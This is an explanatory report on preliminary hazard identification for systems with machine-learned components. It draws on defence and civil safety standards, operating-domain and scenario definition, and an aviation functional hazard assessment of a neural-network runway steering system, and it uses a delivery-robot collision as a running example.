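# Preliminary hazard identification for learned systems: finding system-level hazards before the model is built

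## What is preliminary hazard identification, and what changes when the system is learned?

Preliminary hazard identification is the first analytical step in safety engineering. Before anyone designs a system, a team lists the dangerous situations that the whole system could cause, so that designers can remove them or guard against them. Military and civil engineers have worked this way for decades. Unlike most of their systems, the ones considered here will contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it as rules. A typical example is a camera system that learns to recognise pedestrians from labelled photographs.

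### Harm, hazard, cause and risk

On the evening of 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn, Estonia, drove onto a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A city bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. Tallinn Transport said up to nine people were injured, according to The Machine Record's case database entry *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The robot's operator, Starship Technologies, said the robot had misread the signal because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals.

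The harm in this case is the passengers' injuries. The hazard is the robot's presence in the road while other traffic has the right of way. A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm when the surroundings are unfavourable, so the robot's behaviour would have been a hazard even if the road had been empty and nobody had been hurt. The cause is whatever produced the hazard, which according to Starship was the misread signal.

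A system-level description of the event might be "the robot enters a crossing while the signal is against it". An analyst could have written this before the robot existed, with no knowledge of cameras or software. A component-level description might be "the signal detector reports green when the lamp is red", which nobody can write until someone has decided that the robot will have a signal detector. One system-level hazard also covers many component-level causes, since a failed brake or an outdated map could have put the robot in the crossing against the signal.

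Hazards can also arise away from roads. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) covers a lawsuit by a parking attendant who alleges that a Starship robot knocked her to the ground in 2023. If the allegation is true, the harm is her injury and the system-level hazard is the robot driving into space that a person occupies.

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard known as MIL-STD-882E, defines risk as the combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. Analysts pick one of four severity categories and one of six probability levels, then look up the risk level in a matrix. An accident that could put three or more people in hospital is "critical". Its risk is "serious" if the analysts expect it to happen sometime in the life of one robot, and "medium" if they think it unlikely but possible. An accident that could kill is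 "catastrophic", and its risk is "high" if they expect it sometime in the robot's life. Measured rates are preferable under the standard, but analysts may use verbal estimates where no rates exist, as is normal for a system that hasn't been built.

Documents define "hazard" differently, which changes what counts as one. Under the 1977 edition of the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements*, fuel is a hazard only when it is in the wrong place. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, uses the broader wording "potential source of harm", under which the fuel itself could qualify. The 1977 edition also assigned probability to the hazard, whereas the 2012 edition assigns it to the mishap. The two probabilities could differ greatly for a delivery robot, which may cross on red many times for each time a bus is close.

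### Where the step sits in a project

ASEMS's *Preliminary Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2022), a procedure from the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety manual, places this work in the concept stage, before there is a design. The team starts from the concept of use, a statement of what the users want the system for, and supplements it with checklists, older hazard records and accident histories of comparable systems. The ministry has treated the absence of a design as the defining feature of the activity. An older version of the procedure, MOD's *Preliminary Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2007), bases the early work on function and capability rather than on a design solution.

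Hazard identification starts this early because removing a hazard through design is easy only while the design is still open. MIL-STD-882E ranks this as the most effective remedy, followed by altering the design to reduce the risk, protective devices, warnings, and finally signs, procedures and training. After the Tallinn collision, Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction. A planning team with the same hazard on its list could have considered such junctions before the service began.

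The main product of preliminary hazard identification is a hazard log, a record of hazards and their sources, ratings and status. ASEMS's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) describes it as a live record that stays with the system throughout its life. Instead of deleting an entry, staff close it, mark it as "out of scope" or "not considered credible", and add the justification, so that later readers can see what the team decided and why. At the preliminary stage, the entries are candidate hazards that nobody has yet confirmed, merged or rejected.

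Later work depends on this list. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US advisory body, puts hazard analysis first in a sequence that continues with risk assessment, mitigation, safety requirements, design and testing. If the team overlooks a hazard, nobody rates it, so nobody writes a requirement or plans a test for it. According to the UK hazard log procedure, hazards that are badly defined when they enter the log are also hard to reorganise later because of the audit trail.

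Later work can find some of the hazards that the preliminary analysis missed. In the UK procedures, a second analysis, ASEMS's *SMP05. Hazard Identification and Analysis*, confirms and extends the preliminary one as the design develops. The US standard has analysts look for previously unidentified hazards in the subsystems and again in the integrated system. Accident reports from the field may reveal more. But hazards found at these later stages are harder to remove. A team can also never show that its list is complete, so the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Identifying hazards*, guidance from the University of York, sets the more modest aim of showing that the way the team searched justifies enough confidence in the result.

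### From MIL-STD-882 to civil standards

The first MIL-STD-882 dates from July 1969. By the 1977 edition, contractors had to carry out a preliminary hazard analysis of each alternative concept and review safe and successful designs of similar systems. *MIL-STD-882C* divides the work into Task 201, the preliminary hazard list, and Task 202, the preliminary hazard analysis. The standard later dropped the task descriptions, but the Department of Defense restored them in 2012 after requests from government and industry.

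Under the 2012 version of Task 201, the contractor examines the system soon after the search for a technical solution begins and lists the potential hazards inherent in the concept. The contractor also reviews accident reports, hazard records, test documents and lessons learned from similar and older systems. Each entry must briefly describe the hazard and its causal factors. Task 202 adds a first risk rating and possible mitigations. The list is optional. If a contract invokes the standard without naming any tasks, the contractor must still identify hazards systematically but does not have to produce the list.

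The standard is under review. In *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported for the Department of Defense that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new edition was one option.

Civil practice also starts with this step. Some civil standards cover a technology in any industry, as IEC 61508 does for electronic safety systems, while others cover only one industry. Aviation uses functional hazard assessment, and the car industry uses hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers also bring civil methods back into defence work. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) applies the car industry's functional safety standard to military systems, partly because the military standard gives little detail on how mitigation should vary with risk. Developers of the most capable AI models had adopted less of this tradition by mid-2025. According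 to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), their safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but described no systematic method for identifying hazards.

### What a learned component changes

For ordinary software, engineers write down what each function must do, and a reviewer can compare the program with that specification. A learned component has no such written specification. According to the National Academies, the data specify correct functioning, and this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs, such as every camera image paired with every laser scan. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should produce a response between their labels. This is difficult to ensure for some learning algorithms. Writing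 the missing specification afterwards is also difficult, because it is unclear how anyone would state precisely that an image contains a car.

A learned system can also do harm while every part of it works as built. Many established techniques start from a failed part and trace its effects upwards, so they have no starting point when nothing fails. The National Academies give several reasons why learned perception will never be perfect. The training data may have gaps or wrong labels, and learning methods favour common cases over rare ones. They can also pick up accidental regularities, as did a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. If Starship's explanation is correct, nothing in the robot had broken in the Tallinn incident either. The car industry calls this kind of limit in a working system a functional insufficiency. MIL-STD-882E's definition of a hazard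 already covers such limits, since a dangerous condition need not be a failure, so the difficulty lies in the techniques used to find hazards.

Many learned systems also work in what the National Academies call open worlds, where new kinds of vehicles or objects appear even within the operating domain, the stated conditions the system is intended for. The mix of situations can change too. A medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital may do worse at a hospital with different patients, simply because cases that were rare in its training data are common there.

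The system also takes over work that people used to do, which McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, regard as the most fundamental difficulty. A person who sets out to drive from York to London has only a partly defined goal and fills in the details on the way. An autonomous vehicle has to make those decisions without a human understanding of the world. Automation alone does not create this difficulty. London's Docklands Light Railway has long run without human control and has a good safety record, but barriers keep people off the tracks and signals regulate the trains. A pavement robot has neither protection. A human courier at the Tallinn crossing might have glanced at the approaching bus and stepped back, and no one would have thought to list "looks at the traffic as well as the light" as a function of the delivery service. For a robot, somebody must design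 that function, and it can fail. An ordinary breakdown, such as a loss of communications, also becomes a different problem because there may be no human present to manage it.

These differences affect the choice of technique. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy advises, based on professional judgement rather than measured results, that structured brainstorms and checklists are suitable in many cases, particularly in closed settings where a robot takes over well-understood human tasks. It sees a need for more guidance where the setting is open or the behaviour is new.

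### What stays the same

McDermid and colleagues argue that the established principles of safety engineering still apply to autonomous systems, though the methods need additions. Their process begins by defining the concept and its operating context. They give the example of a humanoid robot that could be physically the same machine in a retirement home and in a factory, but with different hazards in each. The hazards differ because the robot's purpose and surroundings differ, and a team can know a good deal about both before collecting any training images.

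This allows black-box analysis, which uses only the system's inputs, surroundings and outward behaviour. Every system is a black box at the concept stage. A contractor comparing weapon concepts in 1977, for example, had no finished design to inspect. The opacity of a learned model therefore hardly limits the analyst at that point. It causes difficulty later, when engineers have to turn the hazards into requirements on the model and show that the model meets them.

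Some of the difficulties with learned systems do appear at this early stage. A preliminary hazard list should include causal factors, but these are hard to name for a component that will acquire its faults in training. Probabilities are also hard to estimate, because analysts usually take them from older systems and a new kind of robot may have no predecessor. Analysts can also know only part of the system's surroundings in advance. McDermid and colleagues think it is realistic to identify hazards only scenario by scenario in complex settings, which leaves open whether the team has thought of enough scenarios.

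### Three sources of candidate hazards

Experts contribute knowledge of how people will really use, maintain and misuse the system, and they can anticipate events that have never happened. The UK procedure relies on groups because few individuals know about all the hazards and because discussion brings up points that even well-informed people overlook. It also warns that a team without the right expertise will probably miss significant hazards.

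Recorded data, such as accident reports and the hazard logs of similar systems, describe events that have happened and sometimes how often. They can help analysts find hazards they might not think of themselves. For example, a group thinking about how a small robot might hurt people would probably begin with collisions on the pavement and could easily miss passengers falling inside a bus. But the records come from other systems in other places, so analysts have to adjust them for context. A hazard log must also cover events that could conceivably happen but haven't yet.

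In black-box analysis, analysts generate candidate hazards by taking each thing the system should do in a given situation and asking how its outward behaviour could differ. For example, a robot might fail to stop, stop too late, or stop when it should keep moving. The analysts are often the same experts, but they work from a list of functions and situations rather than from memory. This helps most with new behaviour, where there are no experienced people or records to consult. However, the method produces no candidates for a function or situation missing from the list. The UK procedure recommends combining techniques because no single one is likely to be sufficient.

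## What has to be described before anyone looks for hazards?

Before analysts can ask how a system might deviate from what it should do, someone has to write down what that is, where the system should do it, and with whose help. Car makers record this in an item definition ("item" is their standard's word for the system under development). *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) lists its contents as the functional concept, the system's boundaries, its environment, the legal requirements and the other systems it depends on. For aviation, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) starts with the users and their tasks, then describes the operating domain and the system's functions, and finally the narrower conditions for the learned component.

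### The system and the people who share its work

Where a team draws the system boundary affects what counts as the system's own behaviour. Suppose a remote operator can take over a delivery robot that gets stuck. If the boundary includes the operator, a system-level hazard is that the service leaves a robot in the road because the operator answers late. If it includes only the robot, the late answer is part of the surroundings, and the hazard is that the robot waits in the road for help. Either boundary can work, but a team that never chooses one may overlook late answers, because the robot's designers and the operators' managers can each assume that the other has dealt with them.

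The team next describes the system's functions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to identify high-level functions, break them into sub-functions and assign these to parts of the system. A team without a design has only the high-level functions, such as "cross the road when the signal permits".

The team also has to state how much of each task remains with people. EASA sorts AI systems by the authority left to the human user. At level 1, the system supports a person who decides. At level 2A, the system acts automatically, but the user can check every decision and intervene in every action. At level 2B, the system takes some decisions itself while the user monitors it. At level 3A, the user steps in only after an alert, and at level 3B there is no user in the operation. The same function can therefore have different hazards at different levels. A missing alert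 may matter little to a pilot who is watching every action, but at level 3A it means that nobody intervenes. EASA's existing guidance covers levels 1 and 2, and EASA (2026) is a draft for comment that extends it to level 3.

### The operating domain

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for this preparation. The procedure is the first of eight stages, and the team looks for hazardous scenarios in Stage 2. Stage 1 has four activities.

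In the first activity, the team defines the system's autonomous capabilities, meaning what it will do by itself. The team works from a concept definition that the stakeholders have agreed on, such as a set of use cases. The description of the capabilities should also state their limits. For a robot that carries small packages around an office, the team might specify that it can't load or unload them, so safe loading depends on a person.

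In the second activity, the team writes down its assumptions about the operating domain in the operational domain model. The model has to include people and things that play no part in the system's task, such as the bus passengers in Tallinn and the parking attendant in Arizona, none of whom were waiting for a delivery.

The term "operational design domain" can mislead because its meaning varies. In the car industry, it describes the conditions for the whole vehicle. Werner and colleagues point out that EASA uses it for the learned part and calls the system's conditions the "operational domain". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes such domains for AI systems in general, with categories for the application and the human role.

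Hawkins and colleagues regard the level of detail as one of the main difficulties. A laser scanner may not detect translucent doors, and a model of an office that lists only "doors" doesn't show which ones are translucent, so they want the model to include the material of walls and doors. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they split "people" into adults and children because the differences between them affect safety.

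A team could think of the second example much earlier than the first. Small children may run out without looking, so a shuttle should behave differently near them whatever sensors it carries. The robot should stop at a door whatever the door is made of. The material matters because of how laser scanners work, and a team that hasn't chosen a sensor has little reason to write it down. York's answer is for the team to return to the domain model as it learns more about the design. The first version will probably be too coarse in places, and a purely black-box analysis based on it will be too coarse in the same places.

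### How detail multiplies

Too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable. Suppose a team describes a robot's road crossing with five attributes:

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Light | day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Weather | dry, rain, snow, fog | 4 |
| Signal | green, red, out of order | 3 |
| Pedestrians | none, some | 2 |
| Nearest vehicle | none, car, bus, bicycle | 4 |

The number of combinations is the product of the last column, 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 288. Replacing "some" pedestrians with "adults" and "children" raises it to 432. Adding a yes-or-no attribute for an illuminated advertisement near the signal, which Starship mentioned after the Tallinn collision, doubles that to 864. Five more attributes with three values each multiply it by 3⁵, or 243, to 209,952. If the analysts spent one minute on each of ten deviations in every combination, they would need about 35,000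 hours.

One way to reduce the number of scenarios is to cover every pair of values instead of every combination. For the 432 combinations above, 16 well-chosen scenarios cover every pair. *ComOpT* (2021), a tool for testing automated driving, selects scenarios this way for pairs or larger groups and leaves out combinations its users have marked as impossible. According to *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), tests of two- to four-way combinations can find more than 90 percent of software failures. That figure may not apply to a camera model's errors, which could depend on many conditions at once. If the misreading in Tallinn required all three of the conditions that Starship named, scenarios chosen to cover pairs could have missed it.

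Teams can also remove combinations by argument. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) group related attributes, identify which ones depend on each other, and exclude what is impossible or harmless. They then divide the remaining ranges into intervals, using finer ones where safety is more sensitive. They tried most of this method on a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes near. Five variables describe an encounter: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 intervals respectively gives 55,296,000 combinations.

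The researchers first set aside the previous advice and assumed that the other aircraft flies level, which left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations. They then removed those that couldn't physically lead to a near miss, which means passing within 100 feet vertically. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute covers at most about 53 feet per second, so with ten seconds left, it can't come that close if it is more than about 633 feet above or below the other. After also removing encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart, they had 76,416. Their existing simulations, which they hadn't designed for coverage, reached only 2,001 of these, or 2.6 percent.

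The first step made by far the largest cut, and it depends on an assumption about the other pilot. Some of the removed cases would interest a team looking for hazards. For example, the researchers excluded as harmless a combination in which two aircraft are safely moving apart, but bad advice could turn them back towards each other. A reduction that suits testing a finished system may therefore be too severe for hazard identification.

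### Scenes and scenarios

In York's third activity, the team writes the operating scenarios, where the difference between a scene and a scenario matters. Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues gave the usual definitions in *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*, and *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) still treats them as standard. A scene is a snapshot of the fixed surroundings, the things that move or could move, the state of each participant, and the relationships among them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over a span of time, starting with an initial scene and linked by actions and events. It may also include the participants' goals.

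A snapshot of a scene may not be enough for analysts to name the deviation. For example, a robot might be halfway across a road with the signal red and a bus approaching. It may have entered on green and stopped for a child before the signal changed, or it may have entered on red. In the first case the robot should clear the road, but in the second it should never have left the pavement.

Ulbrich and colleagues reserve a third term, "situation", for whatever matters to one participant's decision at a given moment. A cyclist on a physically separated lane is part of the scene either way, but is part of the car's situation only if the car is going to turn across that lane. Other authors use "situation" to mean a scene, and ISO 26262 uses "operational situation" where Menzel and colleagues would prefer "operational scenario".

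Menzel and colleagues sort scenarios into three levels of precision. A functional scenario is described in words, such as a car following a truck round a motorway bend. A logical scenario gives ranges for quantities such as speed and distance, and a concrete scenario fixes a value for each. Hazard analysis starts with functional scenarios because experts have to discuss them and invent variations. The numbers are needed when the scenarios are run in a simulator.

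In *Defining operating scenarios*, York's companion guidance for cars, Hawkins advises making scenarios as simple as possible without losing anything that might affect the hazard analysis. A list of competencies such as "yield to pedestrians and bicyclists" isn't enough, because it doesn't describe the traffic or the weather in which the car must yield. He also advises including foreseeable problems, such as impaired vision or unexpected objects. He cites a public set of scenarios from the self-driving company Voyage as a good example. Each step has a picture, a description of what other road users do, and the result expected of the car, which analysts can compare deviations with.

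The team then has to validate its scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street, so they aim to leave as few as possible unidentified inside the operating domain. They recommend review by experienced people from different backgrounds, simulations that help reviewers picture the same events, and comparison with field data from autonomous systems in service. In the fourth activity, the team assembles the results into an argument that it has found all the relevant features of the domain, described each in suitable detail and identified the relevant scenarios.

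The guidance gives no measure of how much detail is suitable, so this argument depends heavily on the reviewers' judgment, and a new kind of system may have no field data to check that judgment against. Practice can also fall short of the procedure. *Setting AI in context* (2022), which drew on interviews at an automotive supplier, found undocumented assumptions about the surroundings and ambiguity about how the operating domain was defined. It also found that the developers of the driving functions had too little part in defining that domain.

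### Deriving the domain from recorded data

If experts can't fully describe a complex domain, engineers might infer it from records of real operation. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this. Each record is a point whose coordinates are quantities such as altitude difference and vertical speed. Engineers label the points as inside or outside the domain, hold back some of the inside points for calibration and merge duplicates.

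The algorithm then places a bell-shaped function over each remaining inside point. Its value is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. Isolated points get narrower bells, so a single unusual record doesn't bring a large area into the domain. For any new condition x, the algorithm combines the values α₁(x) to αₙ(x) into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

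Two nearby records that each contribute 0.5 give a score of 0.75. If a point labelled as outside scores too high, the algorithm repeatedly shrinks the bell that contributes most. Finally, it uses the held-back points to set a threshold so that no more than a stated share of future inside records, for example 10 percent, should fall below it.

The researchers tested the method on artificial shapes and on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres, whose domains they already knew. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, with a million test points each. More than 99 percent of the points that the method placed inside the domain belonged there, compared with 79 percent (vertical) and 74 percent (horizontal) if every test point had been accepted. But with the 10 percent threshold, the method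 recovered only 59 percent of the valid points for the vertical system and 46 percent for the horizontal one. The 10 percent limit applies to new records from the same source, and large parts of the known domains do not appear in the existing records. Half of the test points were also deliberately chosen close to recorded states, so recovery across the whole domain would probably be lower.

The main objection to inferring a domain from data is that the domain inherits the data's gaps, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge. It leaves out valid conditions that nobody recorded, and it includes recorded unsafe conditions unless engineers label them as outside. In one test, the researchers withheld a region in which the aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and eight seconds of their closest approach. The method wrongly accepted 4.2 percent of the points there without labeled examples of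 what to exclude, and 0.55 percent with them. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses every record, accepted 54.7 percent. Engineers still have to know which conditions are unsafe before they can label them.

Leaving unrecorded conditions out of the domain is cautious only if the operator can keep the system out of them. If a robot company collected all its data in summer, the inferred domain would exclude snow, but its robots might still be on the street when it snowed. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) separates the design domain from the target operational domain, the conditions the real world may present. Analysts who looked for hazards only inside the inferred domain would never consider a robot in snow.

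Defining the domain can also become circular. EASA wants evidence that the data are complete and representative of the learned component's domain, but if engineers derive the domain from the same data, the data will appear to cover it almost automatically. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) start from a domain that engineers have already defined and use data to estimate how often each attribute's values occur. Where there are no real data, they use simulation, then physical assumptions, then expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, they mark the attribute as undefined and investigate further.

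Christensen and colleagues present their method as support for expert work, which seems the right use for it. It can reveal combinations of known quantities that experts overlooked, but it can't add a quantity that nobody recorded. For example, if a robot logs every door it passes but records only their positions, the method won't reveal that the doors' material matters.

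## How does aviation's functional hazard assessment work on a learned system?

Once a civil aviation team has described what an aircraft should do and in what conditions, it uses functional hazard assessment (FHA) to ask what would happen if each function went wrong. The current guidance is ARP4761A, a recommended practice from the standards body SAE International. Analysts need only a list of functions to start, and they ask the same questions whether hydraulics, ordinary software or a neural network will carry out those functions. They can therefore assess a learned system before its model is built, but the assessment won't show where that model is likely to go wrong.

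Analysts apply the method to the whole aircraft and then to each of its systems, and they revise the results as the design changes. *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, a NASA study of the method's gaps by Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues, explains that these results supply the first safety requirements and the starting points for later safety analyses. They also determine how rigorously engineers must verify each function. A mistake at this stage can go undetected even in thorough testing, because the engineers will have tested against the wrong requirements.

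### From a function to an assurance level

The analysts begin by listing the system's functions, including any that it provides to other systems or receives from them. "Slow the aircraft on the ground" is one example. For each function they write at least two failure conditions, one in which the function is lost and one in which it malfunctions without anyone noticing. The brakes might not respond at all, or they might grip harder on one side. If the crew or a monitor detects a malfunction, someone can usually switch the function off, which turns the malfunction into a loss of function.

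Next, the analysts judge how each failure condition affects the aircraft, the crew and the other occupants in every phase of flight. Losing the brakes in cruise does no immediate harm, but losing them on landing can send the aircraft off the end of the runway. Warnings can reduce the severity, since a crew that learns of the loss in cruise can divert to a longer runway. If severity differs between phases, each phase gets its own row in the worksheet.

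The worst credible effect determines the severity class, which in turn sets a probability target and an assurance level. For large aeroplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and EASA use this scale:

| Severity | Effect, in outline | Probability target per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | below 10⁻⁹ | A |
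| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | below 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins or in the crew's ability to cope | below 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins; the crew can easily manage | below 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | No effect on the aircraft's capability or the crew's workload | none | E |

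Each probability target applies to a single failure condition. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would accumulate three million flight hours a year. If a given catastrophic failure had a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the fleet would experience it about once in 333 years. The FAA accepts higher probabilities for the lightest aircraft.

The assurance level sets how much evidence developers must produce to show that they built the function correctly. Aviation needs this second target because probabilities work best for parts that fail at random. EASA explains in its concept paper on machine learning that safety assessments give failure rates to hardware but not to software. Regulators instead rely on a disciplined development process to keep the risk of software errors low enough. A learned component doesn't fit either treatment well, because it is software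 but engineers expect it to make some errors even if they follow the process perfectly.

### A neural network that steers on the runway

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies FHA to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. "DAL A" stands for design assurance level A. The researchers, from General Electric companies, did the work for the FAA to test a way of arguing that a neural network is safe.

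They wanted a harder case than their earlier one, an independent power supply for a flight recorder. That system was rated level D, and its failure would have only minor consequences. Losing power to the recorder doesn't affect how the aircraft flies, but a steering error at landing speed can take it off the runway. Both systems use machine learning, so the difference in severity comes from what each system does.

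In the runway system, three cameras on the nose and wings photograph the runway. Each camera feeds its own runway perception subsystem, which contains an input filter and a neural network. The filter blocks images unlike the network's training data, and the network estimates two values from each image that passes. The crosstrack position *d* is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and the heading angle *θ* is the angle between the aircraft's long axis and the centreline. A flight management system uses the three pairs of estimates to choose a correction, and an autopilot carries it out. The concept has two versions, one with a pilot who can override the autopilot and one with no pilot.

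The worksheet gives each failure condition a row. One of the rows, in shortened form, reads:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | RPS-FC-02 |
| Function | Compute lateral correction parameters |
| Failure condition | Hazardously misleading correction from the combined cameras and perception subsystems |
| Flight phase | Landing |
| Effect | The flight management system may choose a wrong path relative to the runway, making the landing unsafe |
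| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Justification | Misleading data may remove the ability to land safely |
| Minimum assurance level | A |
| Verification method | Preliminary and final system safety assessments |

Paul and colleagues identified six failure conditions, one missing output and one wrong output at each of three levels:

| Level | Missing output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole alignment system | Loss of lateral steering | Incorrect lateral steering |
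| Runway perception | Loss of correction data from all three channels | Hazardously misleading data from the combined channels |
| Neural network | The filter rejects unfamiliar input, so the network produces nothing | The network misjudges a slightly distorted image |

All six have a catastrophic rating and require level A. The researchers offer them as examples rather than a complete list.

Only the entries for the whole alignment system are system-level hazards. An analyst could have written them from the function "provide lateral steering", and they would be the same if the aircraft followed a radio signal instead of a camera image. The perception entries depend on a decision to use three redundant channels, and the network entries on a decision to use a neural network with a filter in front of it. A team at the concept stage would therefore have had only two of the six entries.

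The network entries also use a broader definition of failure. Paul and colleagues class a network's behaviour as a failure condition whenever it could contribute to one higher up in the system, even if nothing in the network has broken. For example, a network that gives a wrong answer for an ordinary image it has never seen is behaving as learned models do. Under a narrower definition, the analysis could miss a functional insufficiency such as poor night vision because no part had failed.

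The catastrophic ratings are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers assumed level A in advance to make the case a demanding test of their safety argument. For the two system-level entries, the justification column repeats the effect column word for word. It omits the aircraft's speed, the width of the runway and what lies beside it, all of which could affect whether people die. The worksheet also has no separate rating for the version with a pilot, although analysts using the method are supposed to consider what the crew could do. A pilot who received a prompt warning might be able to steer manually, so the severity could differ between the two versions.

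### The input filter and the loss of output

The input filter protects against wrong outputs by discarding images that look unfamiliar, for example after a sensor change, which leaves the network giving no estimate. A missing estimate is often safer than a wrong one. A delivery robot that loses its view on a pavement can usually stop and wait for help. But an aircraft that has just touched down is still moving fast and needs steering until it slows, so the worksheet rates a total loss of correction data as severely as misleading data.

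The filter therefore makes the aircraft safer only if another source of steering remains. If one camera's images become unusable, the other two channels can keep working. But fog or heavy rain could make all three sets of images unfamiliar at once. Three filters working as intended would then prevent one catastrophic failure condition but cause another, the loss of all correction data.

An analyst could foresee this conflict before the designers choose a filter or collect any training images. The worksheet already has rows for missing data and wrong data, and comparing their severity shows whether "give no answer" is an acceptable response. For the runway system it isn't, unless the designers add a backup that doesn't depend on the cameras.

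### What the error table adds

The network in the study is a small one that other researchers had published. They trained it on images from a flight simulator, using a model of a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan on a single runway at Grant County International Airport. After cropping each image, they reduced it to 8 × 16 grey pixels. They built one network from each of four conditions (morning, afternoon, overcast and night) and a fifth from all four together. Paul and colleagues chose the fifth for their system and reported its test errors alongside those of the others. The figures below are mean squared errors over the two outputs, so lower is better:

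| Test images | Network trained on all conditions | Network trained only on the condition tested |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Overcast | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Night | 15.7 | 21.6 |

The chosen network's error is four to six times as high at night as in the other conditions. If the figures add squared metres to squared degrees, its typical sideways error could be up to 4 metres at night and up to about 2 metres otherwise. The networks trained on a single daytime condition did far worse at night, with errors between 69 and 103.

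The training data contained 45,118 night images, slightly more than for any other condition, so a shortage of them doesn't explain the difference. Even the network trained only on night images did worse at night than the one trained on everything. The reduced images may contain too little information in the dark, but the results don't establish the cause. Checking only whether the data covered every condition would not have revealed the problem.

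Analysts couldn't have found this weakness from the function table. Its rows distinguish phases of flight, and "landing" covers both day and night. They could have added a row for night landings, since the method includes considering adverse environmental conditions, but they would probably have assigned it the same severity, because steering off the runway is just as dangerous in daylight. Darkness changes how often the network errs, which analysts can't estimate from a list of functions.

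The error table also doesn't give the probability that FHA calls for. An average can hide a few very large errors, and those are the ones most likely to take an aircraft off the runway. The test set is also far too small to establish that probability. Even if the network had made no dangerous errors on its 26,396 test images, that would show with 95 percent confidence only that the rate of such errors was below about one in 8,800 images. This calculation assumes that the images are independent, but consecutive frames from the same simulated run are not. Paul and colleagues list quantifying failure probabilities for learned models as an unsolved problem.

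### Three channels in the same darkness

The researchers rely mainly on redundancy to protect against wrong outputs. They require the flight management system to announce a failure when all three channels disagree for ten consecutive cycles. They assigned this requirement to that system because a single channel cannot detect its own errors.

Redundancy works well if the channels err independently. Suppose each one gives dangerously wrong data on one landing in a thousand, and each flight lasts an hour. All three would be wrong together on 0.001³ of landings, or one in a billion, which is the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Now suppose one percent of each channel's errors come from a condition that affects all three. The rate of joint errors rises to at least 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the limit.

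Night is an obvious candidate for such a condition. Three cameras on the same aircraft are all in the dark at once, and if their networks misjudge the position in a similar way, the channels will agree and the system won't give a warning. EASA tells applicants who duplicate a function to check that the duplicates' errors are uncorrelated. The published data don't show whether the runway system's errors would be correlated across cameras, because every image came from a camera on the right wing.

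The requirement also doesn't define the length of a cycle, so the time to detection isn't fixed. At one cycle per second, the rate at which the simulator captured the images, an aircraft rolling at 60 knots would travel about 300 metres before the announcement. In the version without a pilot, some other system would have to act on the announcement.

To counter the hazard of misjudging distorted images, Paul and colleagues require training data that include all known natural variations in the input that could affect the output. At the system level, they require the perception subsystem to compute the heading angle, but they don't write a matching requirement for the crosstrack position. The subsystem could therefore meet its requirement while the aircraft was parallel to the centreline but well to one side of it. The researchers intended these requirements as illustrations, but the omission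 shows how easily a requirement can leave out part of the hazard it is meant to address.

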